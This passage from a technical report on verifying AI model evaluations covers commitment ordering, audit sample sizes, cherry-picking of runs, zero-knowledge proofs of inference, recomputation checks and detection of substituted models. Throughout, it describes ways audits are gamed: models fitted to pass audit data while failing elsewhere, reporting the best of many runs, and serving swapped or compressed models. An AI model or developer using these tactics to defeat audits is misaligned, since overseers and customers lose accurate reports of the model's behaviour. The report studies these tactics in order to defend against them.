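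The bigger weakness was that the entrants did not have to commit to anything. OpenAI tried all ten questions with an internal model. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the model was still in training that week and solved more of the questions as training went on, so the proofs came from several versions of it. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented. For some questions, they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI believed that at least five of the proofs were probably correct, and changed its mind about a sixth. "Five out of ten" therefore fairly describes what OpenAI's staff and model achieved together, but it isn't a score for any one model under fixed conditions.

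The answers and the entry also came out very close together. Scientific American reported that the mathematicians revealed their solutions early on Saturday, 14 February, and OpenAI shared its proofs at midnight Pacific time at the start of that day. In such cases, the sure way for an entrant to show that it had not read the answers is to publish a hash of its proofs before the answers are released.

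For the next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran every test themselves on ten new problems. They accepted four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs by academic teams that call public models. Each system had to attempt all ten problems in one go, without help, within 24 hours. The organisers copied each team's code to a fresh rented computer, added the problems and collected the output. They then gave the systems animal names so that the referees would not know whose proofs they were grading. At least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The organisers describe the independence of the AI systems as "not verified" in the first batch and "near-guaranteed" in the second.

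This puts the steps in the right order without cryptography. The organisers had the code before the teams could see the problems, so no team could adapt its program to them. Readers have to trust the organisers for this, and First Proof had by then accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. However, the organisers promised to publish the code and logs, which makes their account easier to check. The organisers could not check which weights produced the answers, because the programs reached the models over the internet. Their rule that every model must be open to the public by 28 May, the day testing began, was a rough substitute for a commitment to the weights. It excluded models that a company was still improving, as OpenAI had been in February.

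### Why the model must come first

If a developer commits to a model at the wrong moment, the commitment can be worthless even if the cryptography works. Luck and colleagues studied audits in which the developer commits to a model and then proves, without revealing the model, that it reaches a certain accuracy on the auditor's data. In many designs, the developer sees the data before it has to commit, so it can train a model to do well on those items and badly elsewhere. In their experiments, such models passed with over 99 percent accuracy on the audit data and scored under 30 percent on fresh data from the same source.

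In these experiments, the developer committed to one model and gave a valid proof of that model's accuracy on the audit data. But the auditor wanted to know how the model would treat future customers, and the proof covered only records that the developer had already seen. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that saves money by denying claims. Its model could pass an accuracy audit and still reject many valid claims.

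The same method worked on fairness, producing models that treated men and women almost equally on the audit data but almost completely differently on other data. Both attacks worked even when the attacker knew only part of the audit data. Two standard statistical tests, which compare the averages and spread of the training data with those of the audit data, did not detect the manipulation.

These results come mostly from decision trees, small models that sort records by a series of yes-or-no questions, trained on tables of census, credit and crime data. The effect was weaker in a neural network trained on census data, which averaged 88.8 percent on the audit data and 69.8 percent on other data. The 70-point gap is not an estimate for large language models, but the principle does not depend on the type of model. A language model that has memorised the test questions is a familiar case of the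 same problem.

Luck and colleagues also examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable. In three of the six, the developer supplies the data on which the certificate depends. The other three do not make clear when the developer first sees the test data, and their designers suggest using public datasets, which any developer can study in advance. Luck and colleagues are criticizing what the schemes promise, and do not claim that any of the proofs are technically wrong. Several of the papers give too little detail for a firm verdict.

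Changing the order of the steps fixes this. In the procedure that Luck and colleagues call "commit-sample-prove", the developer first commits to the model. The auditor then draws test items at random from the population of interest and sends them to the developer, who proves how the committed model performs on them. Because the model was final before the items were chosen, the developer could not have fitted it to them. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes such an audit will, with high probability, perform about as well on new data.

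In the audit of the 1,000 prompts, steps 1 to 3 follow this order as long as the developer hasn't seen the prompts elsewhere. The auditor can make the order stricter by writing a larger bank of prompts, for example 20,000, and committing to all of them. After the developer has committed, a public random number that nobody could have predicted determines which 1,000 are used. Even an auditor who wanted to help the developer could not reveal in advance which prompts would be used, though the auditor could still leak the whole bank.

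The repair does not cover every kind of certificate. One of the nine schemes certifies that a developer trained its model with a method that protects the privacy of the people in the training data. The developer can weaken that protection through its choice of training data, without knowing anything about an audit set, so drawing fresh test items does not help. Luck and colleagues leave this problem open.

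### How many fresh items an audit needs

Once the model is fixed, the auditor can work out how far a score may differ from the truth. Luck and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. If an auditor draws n items independently from the population of interest, the chance that the measured error rate is off by δ or more is at most

2·e^(−2nδ²)

For a margin of five percentage points (δ = 0.05) with 95 percent confidence, this chance must be no more than 0.05. Solving for n gives

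n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 737.8

so 738 fresh items are enough. The size of the model makes no difference, nor does the size of the population. Precision is expensive, however. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many items, 2,952, and a margin of one point takes 18,445.

Luck and colleagues turn this into a pass mark by letting the auditor pass any model whose measured error is at most δ above the permitted limit. With 738 items and a limit of 10 percent, a model passes if its measured error is 15 percent or less. An honest model within the limit will then nearly always pass, and one with a true error above 20 percent will nearly always fail. A model with a true error between 10 and 20 percent may pass or fail. This test is quite loose, and they suggest using 10,000 items with a margin of two points, or 40,000 with a margin of one. Either choice keeps the chance of a wrong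 verdict below one in a thousand.

In the running example, the formula gives a margin of 4.3 points for 1,000 prompts, which is too wide to be much use when the measured rate is 3.7 percent. The margin is wide because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any rate, including those near 50 percent, where results vary most by chance. A standard interval that accounts for the low rate puts the true rate between about 2.7 and 5.1 percent.

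Both calculations assume that the developer fixed the model without knowing the items. A larger test does not correct the error that arises when the developer learns the items first. Most of the audit sets in Luck and colleagues' experiments held 1,000 records, more than the 738 that the formula requires, and the largest gaps were still about 70 points.

### Many commitments, one opening

A dishonest auditor can follow every step above and still mislead readers by repeating them many times. For example, it could commit separately to 27 runs, compare the scores, and open only the commitment to the best run without disclosing the others. The opening would be valid and all the transcripts would be real.

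Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena to Meta. Suppose that 27 entries are equally good and that their scores differ only by normally distributed noise. If Φ(x) is the chance that one score falls below x, the chance that all 27 do is Φ(x)²⁷. This equals one half when Φ(x) is about 0.975, or when x is about 1.95 standard deviations above the average. The best score is therefore higher than that half the time, and its expected value is almost exactly two standard deviations above the average.

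| Equally good entries | Expected position of the best, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The early runs add the most to the advantage. Ten runs give more than three quarters of the advantage that 27 give, so a rule against "excessive" testing would leave most of that advantage in place.

In the running example, suppose the true rate is 3.7 percent and the auditor draws 1,000 new prompts for each run. The number of harmful replies then has a standard deviation of about six across runs. The best of 27 runs would have roughly 25 harmful replies, so the auditor could report 2.5 percent. An auditor who wanted to raise alarm could open the worst run and report about 4.9 percent.

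Numbered log entries expose this, because an auditor who opens only entry 14 leaves 26 unopened entries visible. Readers can ask for the rest, or treat them as bad results. The count alone is useful, because a reader who knows that a score is the best of 27 can allow for the two standard deviations. An auditor can also allow for the selection in advance by using more items. By the same inequality, keeping all 27 measured rates within five points of the true rates at once, with 95 percent confidence, takes 1,397 items instead of the 738 needed for a single rate, provided that the developers fixed all 27 models before seeing any of the items.

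A public list of this kind existed in July 2026, when Ramanujan Machine (2026) invited people to use AI to prove a set of published formulas for mathematical constants. The organisers had proofs of some formulas and kept those proofs encrypted at first. Nobody had yet proved the other formulas. The organisers' page shows the name, SHA-256 hash and time of each submission. It has 163 entries, and one entrant appears 26 times. The page also shows that the last entry arrived almost three minutes after the deadline.

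The list also shows that a log needs more than hashes and times. It does not record which problem each entry was for, so the 26 entries could be answers to many problems or repeated attempts at one. Some entrants gave only initials, and a person who wanted to hide repeated attempts could use several names. Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation tries to prevent this by requiring a deposit from every evaluator, so that extra identities cost money. Two of the hashes appear twice, so the public can see that somebody sent the same file again. With a new salt each time, the entries would have looked unrelated.

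Some claims do not need a complete record. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said that each had cost less than 2,000 dollars. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. A computer can check OpenAI's proofs, so their correctness does not depend on how many attempts failed. The number of failures matters only for estimating how often the model succeeds or what a solution costs on average. A safety score is nearly always a rate or an average, so it does need a complete record. A harmful-reply rate, for example, means little if the auditor chose which replies to count.

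A developer can still rehearse on its own computers as often as it likes, because others can't see unlogged runs. Fresh prompts make these rehearsals much less useful, since the developer doesn't have the prompts in advance.

### What happens to prompts after the test

The auditor's commitment hides the prompts only until step 3, when the auditor sends them to the developer's servers. The developer can then read and store them, even if the auditor never opens the commitment, and train its next model on them. If a second audit used the same prompts, the developer would know the test before the model was final, which is the order that Luck and colleagues warn against. Trask and colleagues give this as a reason for evaluators to keep prompts secret from model owners, so that a benchmark stays useful for longer.

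The First Proof organisers met this problem before their test began. To choose suitable questions, they tried many of them on Google's and OpenAI's models. They opted out of sharing data for training, but noted that Google would still keep the prompts for three days and OpenAI for 30. By their reading of the terms, Google could keep a chat for up to three years if a human reviewer had looked at it. For the second batch, they ran their trials only through services that promised not to keep any data. That ruled out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which they later tested, so they could not check in advance whether it would solve the problems easily.

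Once a batch of questions was published, it could not be reused as a test. Abouzaid and colleagues said this of their first ten questions, wrote new ones for the second batch, and planned more for a third. They estimated that a typical mathematician might produce only a few such questions a year. Harmful prompts are easier to write than research problems, but an auditor who tests every major release would still need thousands of them.

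Luck and colleagues suggest three solutions. Auditors can keep gathering fresh data. They can use secure multiparty computation, in which two parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to each other. Or they can audit continuously, using the requests that real users send. Fresh data is the simplest, and the bank of 20,000 committed prompts makes it more manageable. At 1,000 prompts per audit, the bank would last for 20 audits. Since the auditor committed to the whole bank at the start, it can open the used prompts after each audit and keep the rest hidden, and readers can still check that it wrote the last thousand before the first audit began. However, prompts written for today's models may be too easy or irrelevant by the twentieth audit.

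New prompts also make it harder to compare a new model with an old one. But if the developer has kept the old weights, it can serve them again so that the auditor can run both models on the new prompts. Revealed prompts remain a fair test of any model whose developer committed to the weights before the prompts became known, so other evaluators can run them on those weights to check the original score.

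## Experiments with proofs and recomputation

The harmful-reply rate of 3.7 percent describes the audited model only if the committed weights produced the 1,000 replies. Researchers have tested several ways to check this without special hardware. The developer can supply a mathematical proof for each reply, a trusted party with a copy of the weights can recompute the replies, or an outsider can search the text for signs that another model wrote it.

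### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first full demonstration of such proofs for evaluation scores across many kinds of model. Their procedure has four steps:

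1. The developer translates the model into a long list of equations, called a circuit, and generates a proving key and a verification key from it.
2. The developer runs the model on the test items in the ordinary way and saves each input x and output y.
3. For each item, the developer uses the proving key and the secret weights W to compute a proof. The proof shows that weights with the hash H(W) turn x into y.
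4. Anyone with the verification key checks the proofs and confirms that H(W) is the same in all of them.

The simplest way to turn the proofs into a score is to publish them all. Readers can then calculate the score themselves and search the outputs for problems the test did not measure, such as bias against one group. However, a competitor could train a copycat model on the same outputs. A second circuit can check all the proofs and merge them into one, but this takes extra computation and still exposes the outputs. To keep the outputs private, the developer can build a custom circuit that calculates the score and reveals only the result.

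A custom circuit for the 1,000 prompts would also have to contain the grader. If the grader is a language model, the developer has to prove the grader's runs too. But the circuit could then check that every prompt in the auditor's commitment has one reply, so nobody could leave 20 harmful replies out of the score.

The proofs don't have to delay the replies. Under a strategy that South and colleagues call "predict, then prove", the developer answers at once and computes the proof later from the saved input and output. A customer who doubts a reply months after the audit can also challenge the developer to prove that the reply came from weights with the same H(W) as the audited model.

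South and colleagues tried the method on small models, including classifiers of handwritten digits and the language model nanoGPT. They needed a separate proof for every token (a word or piece of a word) that nanoGPT produced.

### How a short proof can cover a long computation

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results. Each result gives an equation:

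y − (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) = 0

For steps that are not sums or products, the developer shows that the input and output appear together in a fixed table. The developer commits to the weights and to every intermediate value, and must then show that all the equations hold. Checking them one by one would take at least as long as running the model, so the checker picks a random number r and tests a single combined equation:

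c₁ + c₂r + c₃r² + … + cₘrᵐ⁻¹ = 0

Each c is the left side of one of the original equations and should equal zero. If any c is nonzero, the combined equation holds for at most m − 1 values of r. With a trillion equations and 2¹²⁴ possible values of r, a false claim would pass with probability below 2⁻⁸⁴. Further random tests of the same kind let the checker evaluate the combined equation from a few opened values. The checker does not need to be present, because the developer can obtain r by hashing its own commitments. The developer therefore cannot know r before it has fixed the values.

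These equations need whole numbers, but language models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after each step. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that imitating floating-point arithmetic inside a proof could make proving more than 1,200 times slower. Designers therefore convert the model to integers first.

For speed, many systems also keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number, which can let false equations pass. With the prime 7, for example, 3 × 4 leaves a remainder of 5, so a system that doesn't guard against this would accept the claim that 3 × 4 = 5. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses the prime 2,130,706,433 and proves that both sides of every equation stay below it.

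### What the proofs cost

Researchers often cite an early figure from zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024). According to Karvonen and colleagues, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (one run through all the layers) of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, plus 986 seconds for the commitments. They also repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days.

That estimate is probably far too high. It multiplies 803 seconds by 2,000, as if every token needed its own pass, but one pass can process a whole finished reply. Solberg calculates that Sable needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM, and the calculation gives that result only if zkLLM's single pass covered about 2,000 tokens.

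| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per forward pass | Yes |
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion | About 2,646 seconds per token | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

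Sable runs on one graphics processor (GPU), and its proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Proving a 4,096-token exchange costs 6.4 cents at public prices. Proving 1,000 of them would cost $64 and occupy the GPU for about 26 hours, which is little for a safety audit before a major release. The proofs would fill about 141 gigabytes, and one processor core could check them in a little over five hours.

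However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs, or twenty audits of 1,000 prompts each, would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg describes, does hide the weights. It also handles a much larger model, although only about 16 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters are active for any one token. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that should follow a given window of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, whereas Sable proves every token, including the random choices and where the reply stops. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what ordinary serving software needs to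 read the same text.

The systems' developers reported most of these speeds themselves. In one of the few outside checks, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) repeated a published test on a 0.27-billion-parameter model and reached 57.1 tokens per minute on an ordinary processor, 89 percent of the reported rate.

Sable and FlashProve both prove the output of an integer version of the model, which differs slightly from the model a company normally serves. This is a bigger problem than cost. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B agree at 86.3 percent of positions when both always pick the most likely token. The effect on benchmark scores is much smaller. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test. Nobody has shown that the rate of harmful replies would be equally stable.

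A developer could run the audit on the integer version, but the score would then describe a model that customers do not use, as happened with the preview of o3. It could also serve the integer version to everyone and accept the small loss in quality. Song points out that an honest developer that keeps serving the ordinary version will sometimes be unable to produce a proof, because the two versions sometimes output different tokens.

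### Checking part of the computation

Song, an independent researcher, proposes to prove the ordinary floating-point computation instead, but only in randomly chosen places. The developer commits to the weights and settings in advance. While the model answers, the serving software records intermediate values, which the developer then commits to. Hashing then selects blocks of the computation, and the developer proves that each is correct within the rounding error that its hardware should produce.

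If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)ᵏ

Song's default accepts any σ below one half and uses 105 checks in each of three groups. If half of one group is wrong, all 105 of its checks pass with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A developer who made 2⁶⁴ attempts would still succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁴¹. Detecting errors in 10 percent of the work with the same confidence takes 691 checks per group and about 6.6 times as much computation for proving. The default therefore rules out serving a different model for a whole reply, but does not guarantee that every part of the reply came from the right model.

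These partial proofs are still prototypes. Song's prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using fewer checks than the default. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only randomly sampled layers and tests this on models from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The largest test was a single run.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, go further and do without full proofs altogether. Their scheme treats a model as a network of neurons, each of which has a value called its activation. Neuron j gets its activation from the neurons that feed into it:

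aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from neuron i, and φ is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The host commits to all the activations with a Merkle tree. The client then picks an output neuron at random and asks for its activation and those of the neurons feeding into it.

Suppose two neurons with activations 2 and 3 feed into the output neuron with weights 4 and −1. The output should be 4 × 2 − 1 × 3 = 5. If the host committed to 5, the client picks one of the two neurons, checks it in the same way, and continues until it reaches the input. If any calculation is wrong, the client rejects the reply.

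Anchuri and colleagues found that differences between models often appear only in the late layers. A path from output to input passes through every layer, including these. Checking isolated neurons would be simpler, but a random neuron in an early layer would usually look correct even when the models differ.

This cuts the host's extra work from minutes to milliseconds, but the client loses the certainty of catching errors that a full proof would give. If a tenth of all paths contain an error, checking 44 random paths has a 99 percent chance of finding one, but if only one path in 10,000 does, the chance is less than half a percent.

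The guarantee therefore covers only hosts that use a substantially different model. In tests on image classifiers and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the path check caught every such substitution. Several attempts to forge a matching record also failed, but no theorem rules out a better forgery. The checks also reveal some weights and activations, so the scheme does not currently keep a model fully private.

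A client that uses two hosts can get a firmer answer, as long as at least one of them is honest. If the hosts disagree about a reply, the client compares their records at the midpoint of the computation, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For a computation of a million steps, the client needs about 20 comparisons to find the first disputed step, which it can then check directly.

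### Why the same prompt gives different replies

A trusted party could check a reply by running the same weights on the same prompt and comparing hashes of the two replies. This seems much simpler than proving the reply, but in practice it usually fails even when everyone is honest, because the order in which a computer adds floating-point numbers affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101.

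*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains how a server's load can change a language model's output. To save time, the server processes requests from several customers together, in a batch whose size depends on how busy it is. GPU software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes, so other customers' requests can change the last digits of a result. This usually doesn't affect which token the model chooses next. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change the choice, and the model then continues from different text.

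Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model one at a time, then sent them again to a busy server. The two replies to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most diverged almost immediately.

Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model gave 80 distinct replies, even though the model always chose its most likely token. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared replies from several commercial services with replies from the researchers' own copies of two models on 100 prompts. The replies never matched exactly, so a hash comparison would have flagged every service.

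Software can add numbers in the same order for every batch size, but this slows generation. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, a server with 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second normally and about 415 when a single request needed repeatable results. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed, replays them in groups of fixed size, and goes back whenever the results differ. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

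An audit of 1,000 prompts is small enough to run in the slower mode. If the verifier and the host use the same hardware and the same deterministic software, their replies should match exactly, so the verifier can check them by comparing hashes. Few commercial services run this way, so most recomputation has to allow for small differences.

### Recomputing replies with Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each token departs from the one the verifier would have chosen. It relies on a shared seed, a number from which the host and the verifier generate the same pseudorandom choices.

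At each step, a language model gives every possible token i a raw score ℓᵢ, called a logit. Many serving programs then add random noise gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and choose the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

With the same seed, the noise is the same for both parties, and only rounding can make their totals differ. The verifier runs its copy of the model on the host's finished reply and calculates a score for each token:

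score = min(z_best − z_sent, Δ)

Here z_best is the highest total that the verifier finds, z_sent is the total for the token that the host sent, and Δ is a cap that stops a few extreme values from dominating the average. Suppose that the temperature is 1 and that there are three possible tokens:

| Token | Logit | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| "no" | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
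| "maybe" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The verifier would choose "no". If the host sent "no", the score would be 0. "Yes" would score 0.1, which rounding could explain, and "maybe" would score 1.5, which is suspicious. In tests with the model Qwen3-8B, 99 percent of tokens from honest set-ups scored zero to two decimal places. With weights compressed from 16 bits to 4, about 1 percent of tokens scored 1.36 or more.

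The verifier already has the whole reply, so it can process all the tokens in parallel, which is often three to five times faster than generating them. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Even a compressed model mostly produces the same tokens as the original, so the verifier has to average many scores before drawing a conclusion.

They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty set-up scores worse than a batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with an AUC of 0.9993. A verifier who must avoid false accusations should look at a stricter version, which counts only thresholds that wrongly flag less than 1 percent of honest batches:

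| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | Compressed memory of earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At 100 tokens per reply, the 1,000 replies in the running example contain 100,000 tokens, ten times the largest number in the table. The average covers the whole batch, though, so it can show that compressed weights produced the replies in general, but not that every reply came from the right model.

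With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method also could not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, even after 10,000 tokens, when the honest comparison group mixed two kinds of GPU. It succeeded when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the host. Combining the token scores differently also helped it detect small faults.

Activation-DiFR, a companion method, needs far fewer tokens. The host stores a short random summary of the model's internal activations, and the verifier compares it with a summary it computes itself. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999, and the method does not need a shared seed. However, a match shows only that the claimed weights produce those activations when run on the text, not that the model generated it.

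The main requirement of both methods is a trusted party with the weights. An auditor who tests a closed model through an API has no copy, so a regulator or another laboratory would have to hold one. That party should check its copy against the developer's published commitment. Otherwise the developer could give it a substitute model and serve the same substitute through the API, and the replies would still match. For Token-DiFR, the verifier also needs the seed, the sampling code and the complete input, including any hidden system prompt and reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to accept or reject.

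Anyone can already use the method on open models by asking for the most likely token at each step, which needs no seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using about half a million tokens from each. Groq's replies were close to the 16-bit reference. SiliconFlow's looked like those of an 8-bit model, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap. A high score therefore shows that a service differs from the reference, but not that the substitution was deliberate or that the replies are worse.

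### Tests that use only the text

Without the host's cooperation, an auditor can examine only the model's replies. Cai and colleagues at Berkeley tested whether the replies are enough to detect a cheaper model. They trained four kinds of classifier to distinguish the text of four language models from that of compressed versions of the same models. Accuracy in the 32 tests ranged from 48.7 to 51.7 percent, which is no better than guessing. Earlier work had reached about 98 percent accuracy in distinguishing models from different families, and 80 percent for larger and smaller models in one family.

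Asking the models to identify themselves did not help much either. They often named their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5 percent of the time. Compression also barely changed benchmark scores. On a general knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent and its 8-bit version scored 77.8 percent.

Cai and colleagues also tried a test that compares the distribution of a service's replies with that of a reference copy. For smaller models, it detected compression less than 20 percent of the time. It did better on larger ones, but when only 20 percent of the replies came from the compressed version, it flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one.

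Services can also report the probability that the model gave each token. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the strongest evidence available from software alone. But many companies do not offer them, and checking them requires a reference copy of the model.

Mei, Tian and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies got much better results from text in *API-TAIL* (October 2026). They observe that honest companies serve the same model with different temperatures, default prompts and repetition penalties, which shift all the replies at once. If a company answers one request in ten with another model, only some replies look strange.

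To measure strangeness, they run the claimed model on each reply and calculate every token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand has 6.9. The score for a whole reply is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the surprisal that the model would produce on average at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. The audit has three steps:

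1. Find the single temperature at which the z-scores of all the replies add up as nearly as possible to zero. This removes most of the shift that honest settings cause.
2. Count the replies whose z-score is still above 3.
3. Compare the count with a threshold. To set it, the auditor generates replies locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that each one exceeds in only 5 percent of honest audits, and takes the highest.

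If the z-scores followed a normal distribution, only about one reply in 740 would exceed 3, so 200 replies would contain 0.27 such replies on average. But the thresholds for 200 replies were between five and eight, because honest settings produce more unusual replies than a normal distribution would.

Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses, including replies from 26 honest services and six substitute models. The worst false-alarm rate for any honest service was 6.9 percent, and most were below 1 percent. They then simulated companies that answered 10 percent of requests with a substitute. For the claimed model Qwen3.8-27B, an audit of 200 requests flagged the company with these probabilities:

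| Substitute | Replies of up to 30 tokens | Replies of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another company | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |

For a second claimed model, Gemma-4-31B, the probabilities were between 0.89 and 1.00. Two older text-only tests, adapted to the same honest configurations, never detected the main substitutes in the short replies.

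In the table, the audit was worst at detecting the previous release of the claimed model. On long replies from the model developer's own platform, it flagged at most 7 percent of simulated companies, even when they used the older release for a quarter of requests and the auditor sent 400 requests. A developer that mixes up two successive versions of its model, by accident or on purpose, could therefore go unnoticed. The audit is also not designed to detect moderate compression, since the legitimate configurations include some compressed weights.

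A single flag does not prove cheating. Suppose that one company in 20 cheats, and that an audit flags 69 percent of cheats and 6.9 percent of honest companies. Only about a third of the flagged companies would be cheats. If the auditor repeated the test with fresh prompts and the two results were independent, about 84 percent of the companies flagged twice would be cheats.

API-TAIL needs only replies from the host, but it also requires the claimed model's weights. For closed models, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, suggest that a trusted auditor prepare each model before release. Many services show a summary of a model's reasoning in place of the full reasoning. The auditor chooses a secret set of words for each model and trains a small add-on that makes its summaries use those words slightly more often.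 Later, the auditor counts the words in a published summary and compares the count with what the claimed model should produce. This can reveal a substituted model of a different family or size. But if the company generates the summary and the answer separately, the test can't show which model wrote the answer.

### Access, cost and strength of evidence

| Method | Access | Cost | What a pass shows |
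|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof (Sable) | The host produces proofs; the checker needs no weights | 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens | The integer version of the committed model produced the whole reply |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | The same, and the weights stay secret | 71 to 93 times ordinary processing | By default, the integer version would choose one particular token |
| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | The host commits to its activations and opens some | Milliseconds of extra work for the host | A substantially different model is very unlikely |
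| Token-DiFR | A trusted party has the weights, seed, sampling code and full input | One parallel pass over each reply | The replies as a group fit the stated model and settings |
| API-TAIL | The auditor has the weights, and only text from the host | Under 16 cents in API fees and two to eight GPU-minutes per 200 replies | No sign that noticeably different models wrote part of the replies |
| Marked summaries (Zhang and colleagues) | The auditor prepares the model in advance, then sees only text | Training one add-on per model | The summary fits the claimed model |

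For an open model, Token-DiFR is the best value, because the auditor can download the weights and checking 100,000 tokens would probably cost less than a dollar. For a closed model, the developer must either give the weights to a trusted party or produce zero-knowledge proofs. FlashProve makes these proofs affordable, but they would certify the integer version of the model, not the version customers use, and FlashProve's default setting would leave most of each reply unchecked. Until proofs cover whole replies from the customer version, a regulator with a copy of the weights could give stronger evidence about the product, if the developer trusts the regulator to keep the weights safe.

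## Experiments with secure enclaves

A developer that would not trust a regulator with its weights might accept a secure enclave, a sealed environment that can report which software it runs. A regulator or cloud company could then run the model on its own machine without being able to read the weights. The enclave runs the ordinary model, so it also avoids most of the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and, as attacks published in 2025 showed, anyone with physical access to the machine.

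### How an enclave proves what it runs

The processor leaves the factory with a secret key inside it. The manufacturer certifies the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the processor encrypts the enclave's data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the operating system cannot read this memory, and debugging tools do not work inside the enclave.

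When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The chip's own code hashes the firmware, the firmware hashes the operating system, and so on. The chip combines these hashes in a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next layer))

Changing any layer, or loading the layers in a different order, gives a different final value.

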